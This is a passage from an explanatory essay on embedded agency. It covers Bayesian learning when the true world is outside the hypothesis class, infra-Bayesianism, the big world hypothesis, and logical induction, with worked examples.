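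Bourgon's reasons concern time and political opportunity. He does not say that the problems were misconceived, and a shortage of time is no evidence that an embedded agent can do without logical uncertainty. His remark about progress does count against the 2014 hope that the problems were tractable enough for work on them to help in time. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee expressing a personal view was more favourable, calling the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and saying that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. That is a real achievement, but the agenda had promised tools for building reliable agents.

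## When the real world is not among the agent's hypotheses

An agent that considers only worlds it can simulate leaves out the one it lives in, as the length-limited version of Solomonoff induction did. This violates realizability, the assumption that the true world is in the hypothesis class and has positive prior probability. Demski and Garrabrant call this assumption a "technical convenience" in ordinary machine learning, but it can be contradictory when the world contains other learners, a setting in which game theorists call it a grain of truth. Without realizability, one strong guarantee about the agent's predictions still holds, but most of what people would like to infer from good predictions no longer follows.

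### What Bayesian learning still guarantees

A Bayesian agent can treat its hypotheses as a panel of forecasters, none of whom has to be right. The probability it gives to a whole sequence of observations x is the average of the forecasters' probabilities, weighted by its prior π:

$$P(x)=\sum_h \pi(h)\,h(x)$$

No term in the sum is negative, so P(x) is at least as large as any single term π(h)h(x). Taking logarithms to base 2 and changing the signs gives

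$$-\log_2 P(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 h(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

The left side is the agent's total log loss, which is the score from Solomonoff's problem with its sign reversed. The agent's total loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. For a hypothesis with a weight of 1/1024, the limit is 10 bits, however many observations the agent makes. Over a million observations, that averages at most 0.00001 bits per observation.

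The derivation does not depend on which world produced the observations. It works because a forecaster that predicts better than the agent gains weight with each success, and the agent ends up copying it before the agent's loss can exceed the limit. Demski and Garrabrant think the common claim that AIXI assumes a computable world is misleading, since AIXI's predictions compete with those of every computable predictor whether or not the world is computable.

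However, the guarantee is only relative, so if every forecaster on the panel is bad, the agent may be just as bad. The hypothesis also needs a positive weight, but not every member of a very large class can have one. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) recounts an earlier result about a set of models for which every Bayesian mixture falls behind by an amount proportional to the number of observations, although another predictor's shortfall per observation shrinks to zero. The set must be too large to list one by one, since otherwise every model could have a positive weight and the bound would apply.

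### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent's only hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.25 and that it is 0.75. The agent gives them equal prior weight. Heads is three times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, so each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by 3. Tails is three times as probable under the first, so each tail divides those odds by 3. After H heads and T tails, the odds are 3^(H−T) to 1.

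The difference between the number of heads and the number of tails never settles. After 100 flips, it is typically about 10, which gives odds of about 59,000 to 1 in favor of one of the hypotheses. After 10,000 flips, it is typically about 100, and the odds are a number with 48 digits. But the difference also returns to zero infinitely often, so the agent keeps swinging from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

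A forecaster who always says "half and half" loses 1 bit per flip, which is the best anyone can do with a fair coin. Either of the agent's hypotheses loses, on average,

$$\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.75}+\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.25}\approx 1.21\ \text{bits}$$

The loss bound keeps the agent's total loss within 1 bit of the better hypothesis's over the whole sequence. So in the long run the agent, like that hypothesis, loses about 0.2 bits per flip more than necessary.

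The agent starts with equal weight on 0.25 and 0.75, so it correctly gives heads a probability of one half. If it never updated those weights, its predictions would stay correct. Learning makes them worse because it shifts weight toward one of the two hypotheses, which are accurate only when weighted equally.

If the coin is slightly biased, with a 0.51 probability of heads, the evidence favors the 0.75 hypothesis on average, and the agent does eventually become certain of it. In simple cases like this one, Bayesian learning converges on the hypothesis that loses the fewest bits per observation compared with the truth, a loss called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. That hypothesis can still describe the world poorly.

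### What else can go wrong

Demski and Garrabrant list five failures for agents without realizability, including oscillation and poor calibration. A calibrated forecaster's 75 per cent predictions come true about 75 per cent of the time. In the coin example, the agent usually gives heads a probability close to either 75 or 25 per cent, but heads comes up half the time in both cases.

Estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad. For example, an agent might face a lottery whose tickets come in several colours and in which one ticket in 10,000 wins $1 million, so a ticket is worth $100 on average. One hypothesis predicts the colours correctly but puts the chance of winning at one in a million. A second hypothesis has the right chance of winning but loses 0.01 bits per ticket on the colours. The first hypothesis loses only about 0.0005 bits per ticket on the jackpot, because jackpots are so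 rare. The agent will therefore become certain of the first hypothesis and value a ticket at $1. Larger and rarer prizes would make the error as large as one likes.

An agent may also be wrong about latent variables, quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, and every hypothesis takes it to be accurate, the agent can predict all the readings and be wrong about the temperature forever. An agent can also predict well while being wrong about causes. Low air pressure causes both storms and a falling barometer, but an agent might consider only hypotheses in which one of these causes the other. Either hypothesis can predict the usual sequence of events well, but an agent that believes the falling barometer causes storms may try to prevent a storm by holding the needle still.

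A nearly correct model does not always do nearly as well as a correct one. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) gives a counterexample in which agents take turns guessing which of two states the world is in. Each agent has a private clue and sees some of the earlier guesses, and a rule determines which ones. For any margin, however small, there are two such rules that differ by less than that margin. Under either rule, agents who know the rule eventually learn the truth, but agents who believe in one rule while the other is in force never do. They fail because the actual rule sometimes hides a guess of 1, and later agents take its absence as proof that the guess was 0. The result does not establish how often the agents go wrong.

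### Why good predictions don't guarantee good actions

AIXI's predictions satisfy the loss bound, but Demski and Garrabrant know of no comparable result for its actions that doesn't assume realizability. If the environment is a random draw from the Solomonoff prior, AIXI earns the highest possible expected reward, but this follows almost directly from AIXI's definition. A variant of AIXI uses Thompson sampling, which means it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts as if that hypothesis were true. This variant eventually performs as well as possible in any environment that a Turing machine with access to random bits could produce. Both results assume that the environment is in AIXI's hypothesis class.

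The bound does not carry over to rewards because it compares forecasters on a single sequence of observations, and every forecast can be checked against that sequence whichever forecaster the agent trusted. But an agent that turns left never finds out what it would have earned by turning right. If it trusts a hypothesis that predicts the left road perfectly but underestimates the reward on the right, it will keep turning left and lose no bits, while missing a better reward every day. Log loss also measures mistakes in bits, regardless of how much reward the agent loses by them. The lottery player's error about the jackpot adds almost nothing to her log loss, but it could lead her to turn down a ticket worth $100 when it is offered for $2.

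*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) surveys economists' results on agents whose choices determine the data they learn from. If such an agent's behaviour settles at all, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which the agent's action is the best one according to its beliefs, and its beliefs are the ones that best fit the data this action produces. A settled agent may therefore have no evidence against its model and still be acting badly. A monopolist with a wrong model of demand may never settle. It can cycle between high and low prices forever if sales at the high price fit a model that recommends the low price, and vice versa. An overconfident agent's actions can generate data that confirm its mistaken beliefs. In one setting, looking further ahead makes things worse, because a short-sighted agent's beliefs converge while a patient agent's may not.

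*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the same framework to AI systems such as language models. Under its definition, a hypothesis class that omits the true process is not misspecified if it contains arbitrarily close approximations to that process. This exception is unlikely to apply to embedded agents, because there is a limit to how close an approximation any particular agent can store and run.

### Infra-Bayesianism

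The usual remedy is agnostic learning, in which the learner makes no assumption about the world and aims only to do about as well as the best member of some class. The loss bound gives such a guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that these guarantees are hard to obtain for anything beyond prediction from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from rewards, an agnostic learner usually needs an impossible amount of data.

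Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (Diffractor) proposed infra-Bayesianism as an alternative in 2020. They accept in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that an agent cannot have a complete and easily computed description of a world that contains it. But the world may still have some simple properties, such as "every other bit is a 0", and the agent can learn those. A hypothesis then describes part of the world and leaves the rest unspecified.

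Formally, such a hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed if it contains all its limit points. The hypothesis "every other bit is a 0" is the set of all distributions in which those bits are certain to be 0, with no restriction on the remaining bits.

An ordinary Bayesian has to guess about the rest of the world, and a bad guess about one part can spoil what the agent learns about another. Suppose that even-numbered bits are 0 with a probability of 60 per cent and odd-numbered bits are 0 with a probability of 90 per cent. One hypothesis is right about the even bits but treats the odd ones as fair coin flips. A second treats the even bits as fair flips and gives the odd ones a 60 per cent chance of being 0. For each pair of bits, the first hypothesis has an expected log loss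 0.53 bits higher than the true distribution's, while the second's is 0.36 bits higher. The agent therefore becomes certain of the second hypothesis and gives up a correct belief about the even bits because of an error about the odd ones. A credal set that fixes only the even bits' probability at 60 per cent would not be ruled out, since no pattern in the odd bits counts against it.

An infra-Bayesian agent calculates each policy's expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set, then picks the policy for which this value is highest. Diffractor and Vanessa call the imaginary opponent who selects the worst case "Murphy". If the actual world is in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least this worst-case value. In an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy objects to the simpler method of averaging over the set, arguing that any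 average turns the set back into an ordinary prior, whose guarantees cover only worlds that match it.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and receives a reward. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process resets both probabilities each round. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always picks the second arm. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the two ranges, and a sufficiently odd prior would favour the first arm. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior also favours the second. With ranges of 0.3–0.9 and 0.4–0.7, the two agents would choose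 differently, because the first arm would have the higher average under a uniform prior, 0.6 against 0.55, while the second would still have the better worst case.

#### Learning without contradicting earlier plans

Worst-case planning causes trouble when the agent learns something. In an example by Diffractor and Vanessa, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments, COPY or REVERSE HEADS, and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, the reward is 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the reward after tails is 0.5 whatever the agent says, while the reward after heads is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

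Saying "tails" after tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. Given that choice, the agent's plans for the other result have these expected rewards before the flip:

| Plan if the coin shows heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should plan to say "tails". But if the coin shows heads and the agent forgets about the branch in which it showed tails, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers then have the same worst case, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

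The solution is to remember what each environment would have contributed in the branch that did not happen, which is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts back restores the figures in the table. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a set whose members each have a probability distribution, a scale factor for the member's remaining weight, and an offset for the expected reward from branches the agent has ruled out. Kosoy credits the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler with an equivalent rule in a different mathematical form.

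#### What the theory guarantees and what it costs

Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent use simplified models without assuming they are true. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes models that lump many detailed states of the world together and give a set of possible transitions between the lumps. An agent can ignore the details within a lump and still have a guarantee about its performance in the full world. Similarly, the bridge designer may be right that a beam will bend by no more than a certain amount, even though her model of steel is false.

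Guarantees for an agent that has to learn which partial hypothesis is right are more recent. Kosoy and Pathak study robust bandits, in which an adversary chooses the outcomes within limits that the true hypothesis sets. They measure the learner's regret over T rounds as

$$R_T = T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

where r_t is the reward in round t and V* is the highest expected reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. When the hypotheses are linear equations and both the arms and the outcomes form balls, they give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) and whose regret grows roughly as the square root of T. The regret per round thus shrinks toward zero.

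Their simpler algorithm, with a weaker bound, shows how this is possible. The learner maintains an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that represents the combinations of arms and outcomes it has learned to expect. It chooses the arm with the best worst case within the ellipsoid and plays it for a block of rounds. If the average outcome of the block falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can't be many of them. In the other blocks, the outcomes were about as good as the learner had counted on. The learner doesn't need to learn about moves the adversary never makes, so it may never discover everything the adversary could do.

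Small changes to the problem make it intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, the learner's task becomes NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless the P ≠ NP conjecture is false. Learning the hypothesis can be hard even when finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy.

The guarantee is also limited, because V* is only what the true hypothesis guarantees against an adversary, and a less hostile world may offer far more. Infra-Bayesianism still needs a form of realizability, since one of the agent's partial hypotheses has to be true. The hypothesis "anything can happen" is always true but guarantees nothing, so the theory's usefulness depends on finding hypotheses that are both true and informative.

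Aryal and colleagues, who built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, measured how much reward an agent gives up by being cautious. Their test has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, pulling the better arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while each Bayesian agent starts with one. The table shows results for Bayesian agents that always pick the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is relative to someone who knows which world they are in.

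| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it an advantage only over a Bayesian agent with a grossly mistaken prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret equaled the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times. The medians somewhat overstate this disadvantage because they leave out the Bayesian's rare disasters, which cause very large losses. The program handles only small problems in which actions have no lasting effects, and its regret still grows in proportion to time. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy and Appel's later extension of the theory to worlds that contain the agent, has a different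 purpose.

### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) is that in many decision problems, "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". They conclude that such an agent should keep adapting instead of looking for a final answer.

Suppose an agent can store only one number and has to predict each day's temperature at noon. The best fixed number is the yearly average, which is far off in January and July. If the agent instead replaces its number with each new reading, it will usually be off by only a few degrees. The seasons follow a fixed pattern, but the agent is too small to store it, so it has to keep updating its number as if the pattern itself were always changing.

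*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this view with the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), who argue that neural networks represent the world in more similar ways as they grow. If these representations converge on the process that generates reality, an agent might finish most of its learning before it is deployed, whereas if the big world hypothesis is right, it will always have to decide what to remember and what to forget. No agent can simulate a world that contains it, so the argument from embeddedness supports Javed and Sutton on complete models. It leaves open how much a large network could learn once and for all about the parts of the world that matter to its task.

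#### An agent made of its world

Earlier work on the big world hypothesis imposed a limit on the agent from outside, for example by capping its memory or computing time. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives the limit from the agent's place in its world. The environment is universal, meaning it can simulate any algorithm. It is also local, meaning every small part changes by the same rule, depending on a finite number of neighbouring parts. The Game of Life is an example.

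The agent is an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states, that occupies a finite region of this environment. The environment's rule carries out the agent's computations. Only nearby cells can affect the region within a given number of steps, and Lewandowski and colleagues consider the case in which these cells are exactly the agent's inputs. They prove that this case is equivalent to the standard setup, in which an agent with a memory acts on a world it can only partly observe. An embedded agent can therefore be described dualistically, provided that everything that affects it, including a blow that damages it, counts as an input.

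The automaton remains limited, however large it is. Without input, one with 1,000 internal states must return to an earlier state within 1,000 steps and repeat itself from then on, whereas the environment need never repeat.

To say what a limited agent should do, Lewandowski and colleagues define a quantity called interactivity:

$$\mathbb{I}=K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

"Past" and "future" stand for the agent's inputs and outputs before and after the present, up to some horizon. K is Kolmogorov complexity, and the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future given the past as input. To score high, an agent must behave in complex ways that its past makes predictable. It scores low if it does the same thing forever, because its future is simple, or if it acts at random, because its past doesn't help predict its future.

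Their main theorem is that the highest interactivity an agent can reach lies between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, up to a constant. More capacity thus always allows more interactivity. The proof of the upper limit appears to need a further condition, because it assumes that the automaton produces the whole record of behaviour, which also includes inputs from outside. If the surroundings repeat a very long random string, the inputs are both complex and predictable from the past, even when the automaton is tiny. The upper limit is more likely to hold for an agent that observes only its own actions, which is the case they tested.

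Since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, their practical version uses prediction errors. The agent tries to predict its own future behaviour, and its score is the error of a frozen copy of its predictor minus the error of a copy that keeps learning. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal by this measure. This follows largely from how the score is defined, because if the predictor stops changing, the two errors are identical and the score is zero. The proof does not show that an agent with another goal, such as running a power grid, does best by never settling on a policy. Lewandowski and colleagues say the idea that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting is speculative.

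#### The experiment with deep networks

In the experiment, an agent's only input was its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A linear predictor learned to forecast the actions, while a deep neural network chose them to maximize the score. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of deep network. One was linear, so its layers together could only compute weighted sums of the inputs. The other used ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

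The linear network kept its score up by producing slowly changing waves, which a fixed predictor could follow briefly and a learning predictor could follow indefinitely. The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure. Adding width to the linear network helped a little, and adding depth helped a lot.

A wide enough ReLU network can compute anything a linear one can, so its collapse points to a problem with training rather than with what it can represent. Other researchers have found that deep networks can lose the ability to learn after long training, and Lewandowski and colleagues suspect something similar here. They also point to a possible flaw in the test. The networks had at most four layers, but the training method worked back through 10 simulated steps, which made them behave like networks up to 40 layers deep. This can make training unstable, which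 may explain part of the difference.

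## When the agent cannot work out what a hypothesis implies

An agent may have the true world among its hypotheses and still be unable to learn that this hypothesis is true. To update by Bayes' rule, the agent needs the probability that each hypothesis assigns to its observations, and it doesn't know that probability if it cannot run the hypothesis. Since no agent can run a world that contains it, any embedded agent that considers its actual world will have this problem for at least some observations.

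### A record that the agent cannot score

Suppose that a program W simulates the weather on a planet and prints one bit per day, 1 for rain and 0 for dry. Day n takes 2^n seconds to compute. The agent has the whole source code, and its computer took a little over three weeks to compute the first 20 days. Day 30 alone would take 34 years, and day 60 about 37 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

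The agent suspects that it lives on this planet. It switched on its rain sensor on day 51, and it now has a record e of ten days, nine wet and one dry. Its only other hypothesis, C, is that a fair coin decides each day's weather. It began with equal confidence in both, and Bayes' rule gives its new confidence in W:

$$P(W\mid e)=\frac{P(W)\,P(e\mid W)}{P(W)\,P(e\mid W)+P(C)\,P(e\mid C)}$$

The coin hypothesis assigns the record a probability of 1/1024. W is deterministic, so it assigns the record a probability of 1 if it prints exactly those ten bits and 0 otherwise. The agent's confidence in W should therefore be either 1024/1025 or zero. The source code determines which value is correct, but the agent will never finish the calculation.

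The agent could guess, giving each bit that W has yet to print a probability of one half. The record is then as probable under W as under the coin, and no record, however long, will favour either. But this guess ignores the fact that W printed a 1 on 18 of the 20 days that the computer has finished. If the agent expects W to continue in the same way, and treats the days as independent, the record is about 40 times as probable under W as under the coin. That is a sensible use of the evidence, but standard probability theory does not justify it, because under that theory P(e | W) can only be 0 or 1.

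Calculation can also change the agent's opinion about the world long after its observations. If a mathematician found a fast way to run W, and W turned out to print the ten bits, the agent should become almost certain of W without seeing any more weather. Scientists reason this way too. Astronomers had known for decades about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain, and they counted it as strong evidence for general relativity when that theory turned out to imply it. A logically omniscient Bayesian would never revise its beliefs this way, since it would have given every theory full credit for the anomaly from the start. Philosophers call the difficulty of accounting for such revisions the problem of old evidence.

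### Coherence and why no program achieves it

To reason about W, the agent needs probabilities for sentences such as "W prints 1 on day 60". Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can express such sentences, because it can describe the running of any program. In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman laid down what it means for probabilities over the sentences of a formal theory to be coherent:

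- A sentence that the theory proves has probability 1.
- A sentence that the theory refutes has probability 0.
- If the theory proves that two sentences are not both true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Probabilities that meet these conditions are equivalent to a distribution over all the consistent ways of assigning true or false to every sentence. They also require the reasoner to be logically omniscient. A proof in Peano arithmetic can follow a run of W step by step, however long the run, so a coherent reasoner is already certain about day 60.

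No program can compute coherent probabilities for Peano arithmetic, even approximately. Suppose one could compute them to within 0.1. Then we could write a program D that uses it to estimate the probability of the sentence "D prints 1". (Kleene's recursion theorem allows D to refer to its own code.) D prints 1 if the estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise. If D prints 1, its run proves the sentence, so the correct probability is 1. If D prints 0, its run disproves the sentence, so the correct probability is 0. In both cases the estimate is off by more than 0.1, which contradicts the assumption.

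One further condition, also due to Gaifman, makes matters worse. It concerns claims that some number has a property ψ:

$$P(\exists x\,\psi(x))=\lim_{n\to\infty}P\big(\psi(0)\vee\psi(1)\vee\dots\vee\psi(n)\big)$$

The condition is attractive because it means a reasoner who has checked every instance of a general law will believe the law. But *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that coherent probabilities with this property must give 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so none can define these probabilities either, which makes them much further from computable than an ordinary uncomputable quantity.

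Without the condition, Mercier and colleagues can construct coherent probabilities that a program approaches in the limit. The construction goes through a list of all sentences and accepts each one unless those already accepted refute it. A program can't tell that no refutation exists, but it can assume there is none and revise its answers whenever it finds one. Each answer is eventually right, though nobody can tell when. Mercier and colleagues consider such probabilities useless to finite beings, because there is no bound on the remaining error at any stage.

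### Beliefs that swing with each new theorem

A more modest plan is to start with an incoherent but computable prior and correct it as the agent finds proofs. The agent might treat every basic sentence as an independent coin flip, then condition on each theorem its theorem-prover finds as if it were an observation, but this approach can fail badly.

Suppose the theorem-prover examines a short program that prints 1 if W prints 1 on day 60, or if some unrelated and very long computation succeeds. From the source code alone, it proves "if W prints 1 on day 60, this program prints 1". The prior assigned equal probability to the four combinations of the two programs' outputs, and the theorem rules out the one in which W prints 1 and the short program doesn't. W prints 1 in only one of the remaining three, so the agent's probability for rain on day 60 falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Ten such theorems, each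 about a different program, lower it to 1/1025.

Other programs print 1 if W prints 0 on day 60, or if some other long computation succeeds. Each theorem about one of these doubles the odds that W prints 1. If the odds were 1,024 to 1 against, twenty such theorems would make them 1,024 to 1 in favour, and twenty more of the earlier kind would reverse the change. The agent will swing between being nearly certain of rain and nearly certain of a dry day for as long as the theorem-prover alternates between the two kinds. None of the theorems is evidence about day 60, since anyone can write such programs whatever W prints.

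The swings are possible because the prior probability that all the theorems so far are true shrinks to zero as theorems accumulate. If it stayed above some positive number, the probability of "the theorems so far, and rain" and the probability of "the theorems so far" would both settle, and so would their ratio, which is the agent's belief in rain. Solomonoff's prior has the same weakness. *Logical Induction* points out that the probability this prior gives jointly to the axioms of Peano arithmetic must go to zero, so beliefs conditioned on more and more of them "may misbehave".

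### Logical induction

"Logical Induction", a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, requires only that a reasoner's mistakes not be easy to exploit. It gives up the requirement that the reasoner's beliefs be coherent at any finite time.

#### Sentences as bets

Each day, the reasoner publishes a price for every sentence. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) interprets a belief of 50 per cent as a willingness to buy or sell shares at 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow "deductive process" adds theorems to a list. On day n, the list might contain everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in n characters or fewer.

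A trader is a program that places orders each day based on the prices so far. It must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices. To see why, let D be a program that prints 1 if today's price for "D prints 1" is below 50 cents, and 0 otherwise. A trader that could jump from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above would make money at any price. If its orders change continuously, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

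#### The criterion

Shares in "W prints 1 on day 60" might cost 30 cents while shares in "W prints 0 on day 60" cost 20. W's code makes it easy to prove that exactly one of these sentences is true. A trader can therefore buy one share of each for 50 cents, and once the proof is on the list, the pair is worth $1 whichever sentence is true, even if nobody has run W. If the market keeps underpricing such pairs for one day after another, the trader can repeat this forever. By waiting for each proof before buying again, it never has more than 50 cents at risk.

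The formal definition of exploitation collects all the values that a trader's holdings might have:

$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ consistent with the theorems listed by day }n\Big\}$$

T_i is what the trader bought and sold on day i, including the cash it paid or received. 𝕎 assigns true or false to every sentence, and the value of the trader's holdings depends on that assignment. A trader exploits the market if these values are bounded below but not above, so that it can gain without limit while risking a limited amount. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

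This criterion weakens an older argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's probabilities should never allow a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem that his customer doesn't know can make a Dutch book against her, so only a logically omniscient customer is safe. A customer who meets the new criterion is protected only against bookmakers with limited computing time.

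#### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm keeps a list of all efficient traders and takes more of them into account each day. One subroutine puts every trader on a budget. Another adds up the orders of the budgeted traders, so that they act as a single large trader, and this trader would exploit the market if any of its members could. A third looks for prices that leave the large trader nothing to gain. For a single sentence, such a price exists because of continuity. For many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees suitable prices. (The theorem states that a continuous map from a ball or a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was.)

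A toy market for the sentence "the 10^1,000,000th decimal digit of pi is a 7" has two traders. At a price of p dollars, one orders 9 × (0.1 − p) shares and the other 0.5 − p shares, where a negative order is a sale. The orders cancel when

$$9(0.1-p)+(0.5-p)=0,\qquad\text{so } p=0.14$$

At 14 cents, the optimist buys 0.36 of a share from the other trader. If the two keep trading over many such digits, and a tenth of the digits turn out to be 7s, the optimist pays 14 cents for shares worth 10 cents on average. It eventually runs out of money and stops trading, and the price falls to 10 cents.

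The general theorem about such cases requires the sentences to look random to every efficient method, including methods that use the market's own prices. If no such method can pick out far digits of pi that are 7s more or less often than one time in ten, the price of a bet that a far digit is a 7 approaches 10 cents, well before anyone can compute the digit. Applying the theorem to pi assumes that its digits are this unpredictable. Once someone computes a digit, the price of the bet moves to $0 or $1.

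By the same theorem, if W prints a 1 on nine days out of ten and no efficient method can predict which days, the market will come to price rain on far-off days near 90 cents. The agent with the rain sensor can use this price as the probability that W gives to rain, which it previously lacked. Its record then favours W over the fair coin. However, the agent could not use such a price to distinguish W from a coin that comes up rain nine times out of ten. To do that, it would need to find a finer pattern in W's output or run the program.

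### What the theorems guarantee

Garrabrant's group proved that an algorithm meeting the criterion exists, and then derived dozens of properties from the criterion alone. The most important for reasoning about a program like W are these:

| Property | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of each sentence settles. | The price of "W prints 1 on day 60" cannot swing for ever. |
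| Coherence in the limit | The final prices are coherent in Gaifman's basic sense. | "W prints 1" and "W prints 0" end with prices that add up to $1. |
| Provability induction | If a program can quickly write down a series of provable sentences, the nth has a price near $1 by day n, once n is large enough. | If W never prints three 0s in a row, the market learns to expect this of days that nobody has simulated. |
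| Learning of relations | Prices come to respect linear relations between sentences in a series. | If W always prints 1 when a second program does, rain under W will cost at least about as much as a 1 from the second program. |
| Self-trust | Today's price already equals, nearly, the price that the market expects to set later. | The market does not price rain at 60 cents while expecting to raise the price to 90. |

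The proofs all show that if a market lacked the property, some trader could grow rich. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy below 40 and sell above 60, earning at least 20 cents per cycle while never risking more than 40 cents. No trader can exploit a logical inductor this way, so its prices can't swing endlessly like the probabilities of the agent that conditioned on theorems.

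Provability induction shows most clearly that a logical inductor does more than wait for proofs. The sentences must be quick to write down, but their proofs can be arbitrarily long. *Logical Induction* compares this to G. H. Hardy receiving unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before proving it.

The market also handles D, the program used to show that coherent probabilities are uncomputable. If a new version of D reads the price each day, the price approaches 50 cents and stays so close that no efficient trader can tell whether it is just above or just below. This matters for an embedded agent because the output of a program that simulates the agent's world may depend on the agent's own beliefs. Reflective oracles avoid a similar contradiction by randomizing, but that approach still assumes logical omniscience.

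A logical inductor can learn from observation as well. If new symbols stand for the readings of a sensor, the agent can add each reading to its axioms and remain a logical inductor. Its final prices also compare well with Solomonoff's predictor M. There is a positive constant C such that, for every string of readings σ,

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma) > C\cdot M(\sigma)$$

On any sequence, however long, the log loss of the final prices exceeds that of Solomonoff's predictor by less than a fixed number of bits. There is no such bound in the other direction. The final prices give positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, whereas Solomonoff's prior gives Peano arithmetic probability zero. But an agent would need infinite time to compute the final prices, so it will not have them on any particular day.

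### What the guarantees leave open

Nearly every theorem about logical induction describes what happens once n is large enough, and none gives a useful bound on how large n must be. A logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if all its prices were set to zero on day 23. This supports an Open Philanthropy adviser's objection to MIRI's long-run guarantees. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no practical estimate of how much computation the reasoner will need for a given task.

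Mercier and colleagues' objection to probabilities computable only in the limit also applies to the final prices. Garrabrant's group can answer that many of its theorems concern the prices along the way, but without rates of convergence this answer is weaker than it seems. Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians also rely on long-run results, but statisticians know how fast their estimates improve as the sample grows.

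Calibration has a similar weakness. Among sentences that the market prices near 80 cents, about 80 per cent will be true, if that proportion converges. It might not converge if sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are all true or all false depending on one distant digit of pi. Then 50 cents is the right price for every sentence, but nearly all of a billion sentences priced at 50 cents may turn out to be true.

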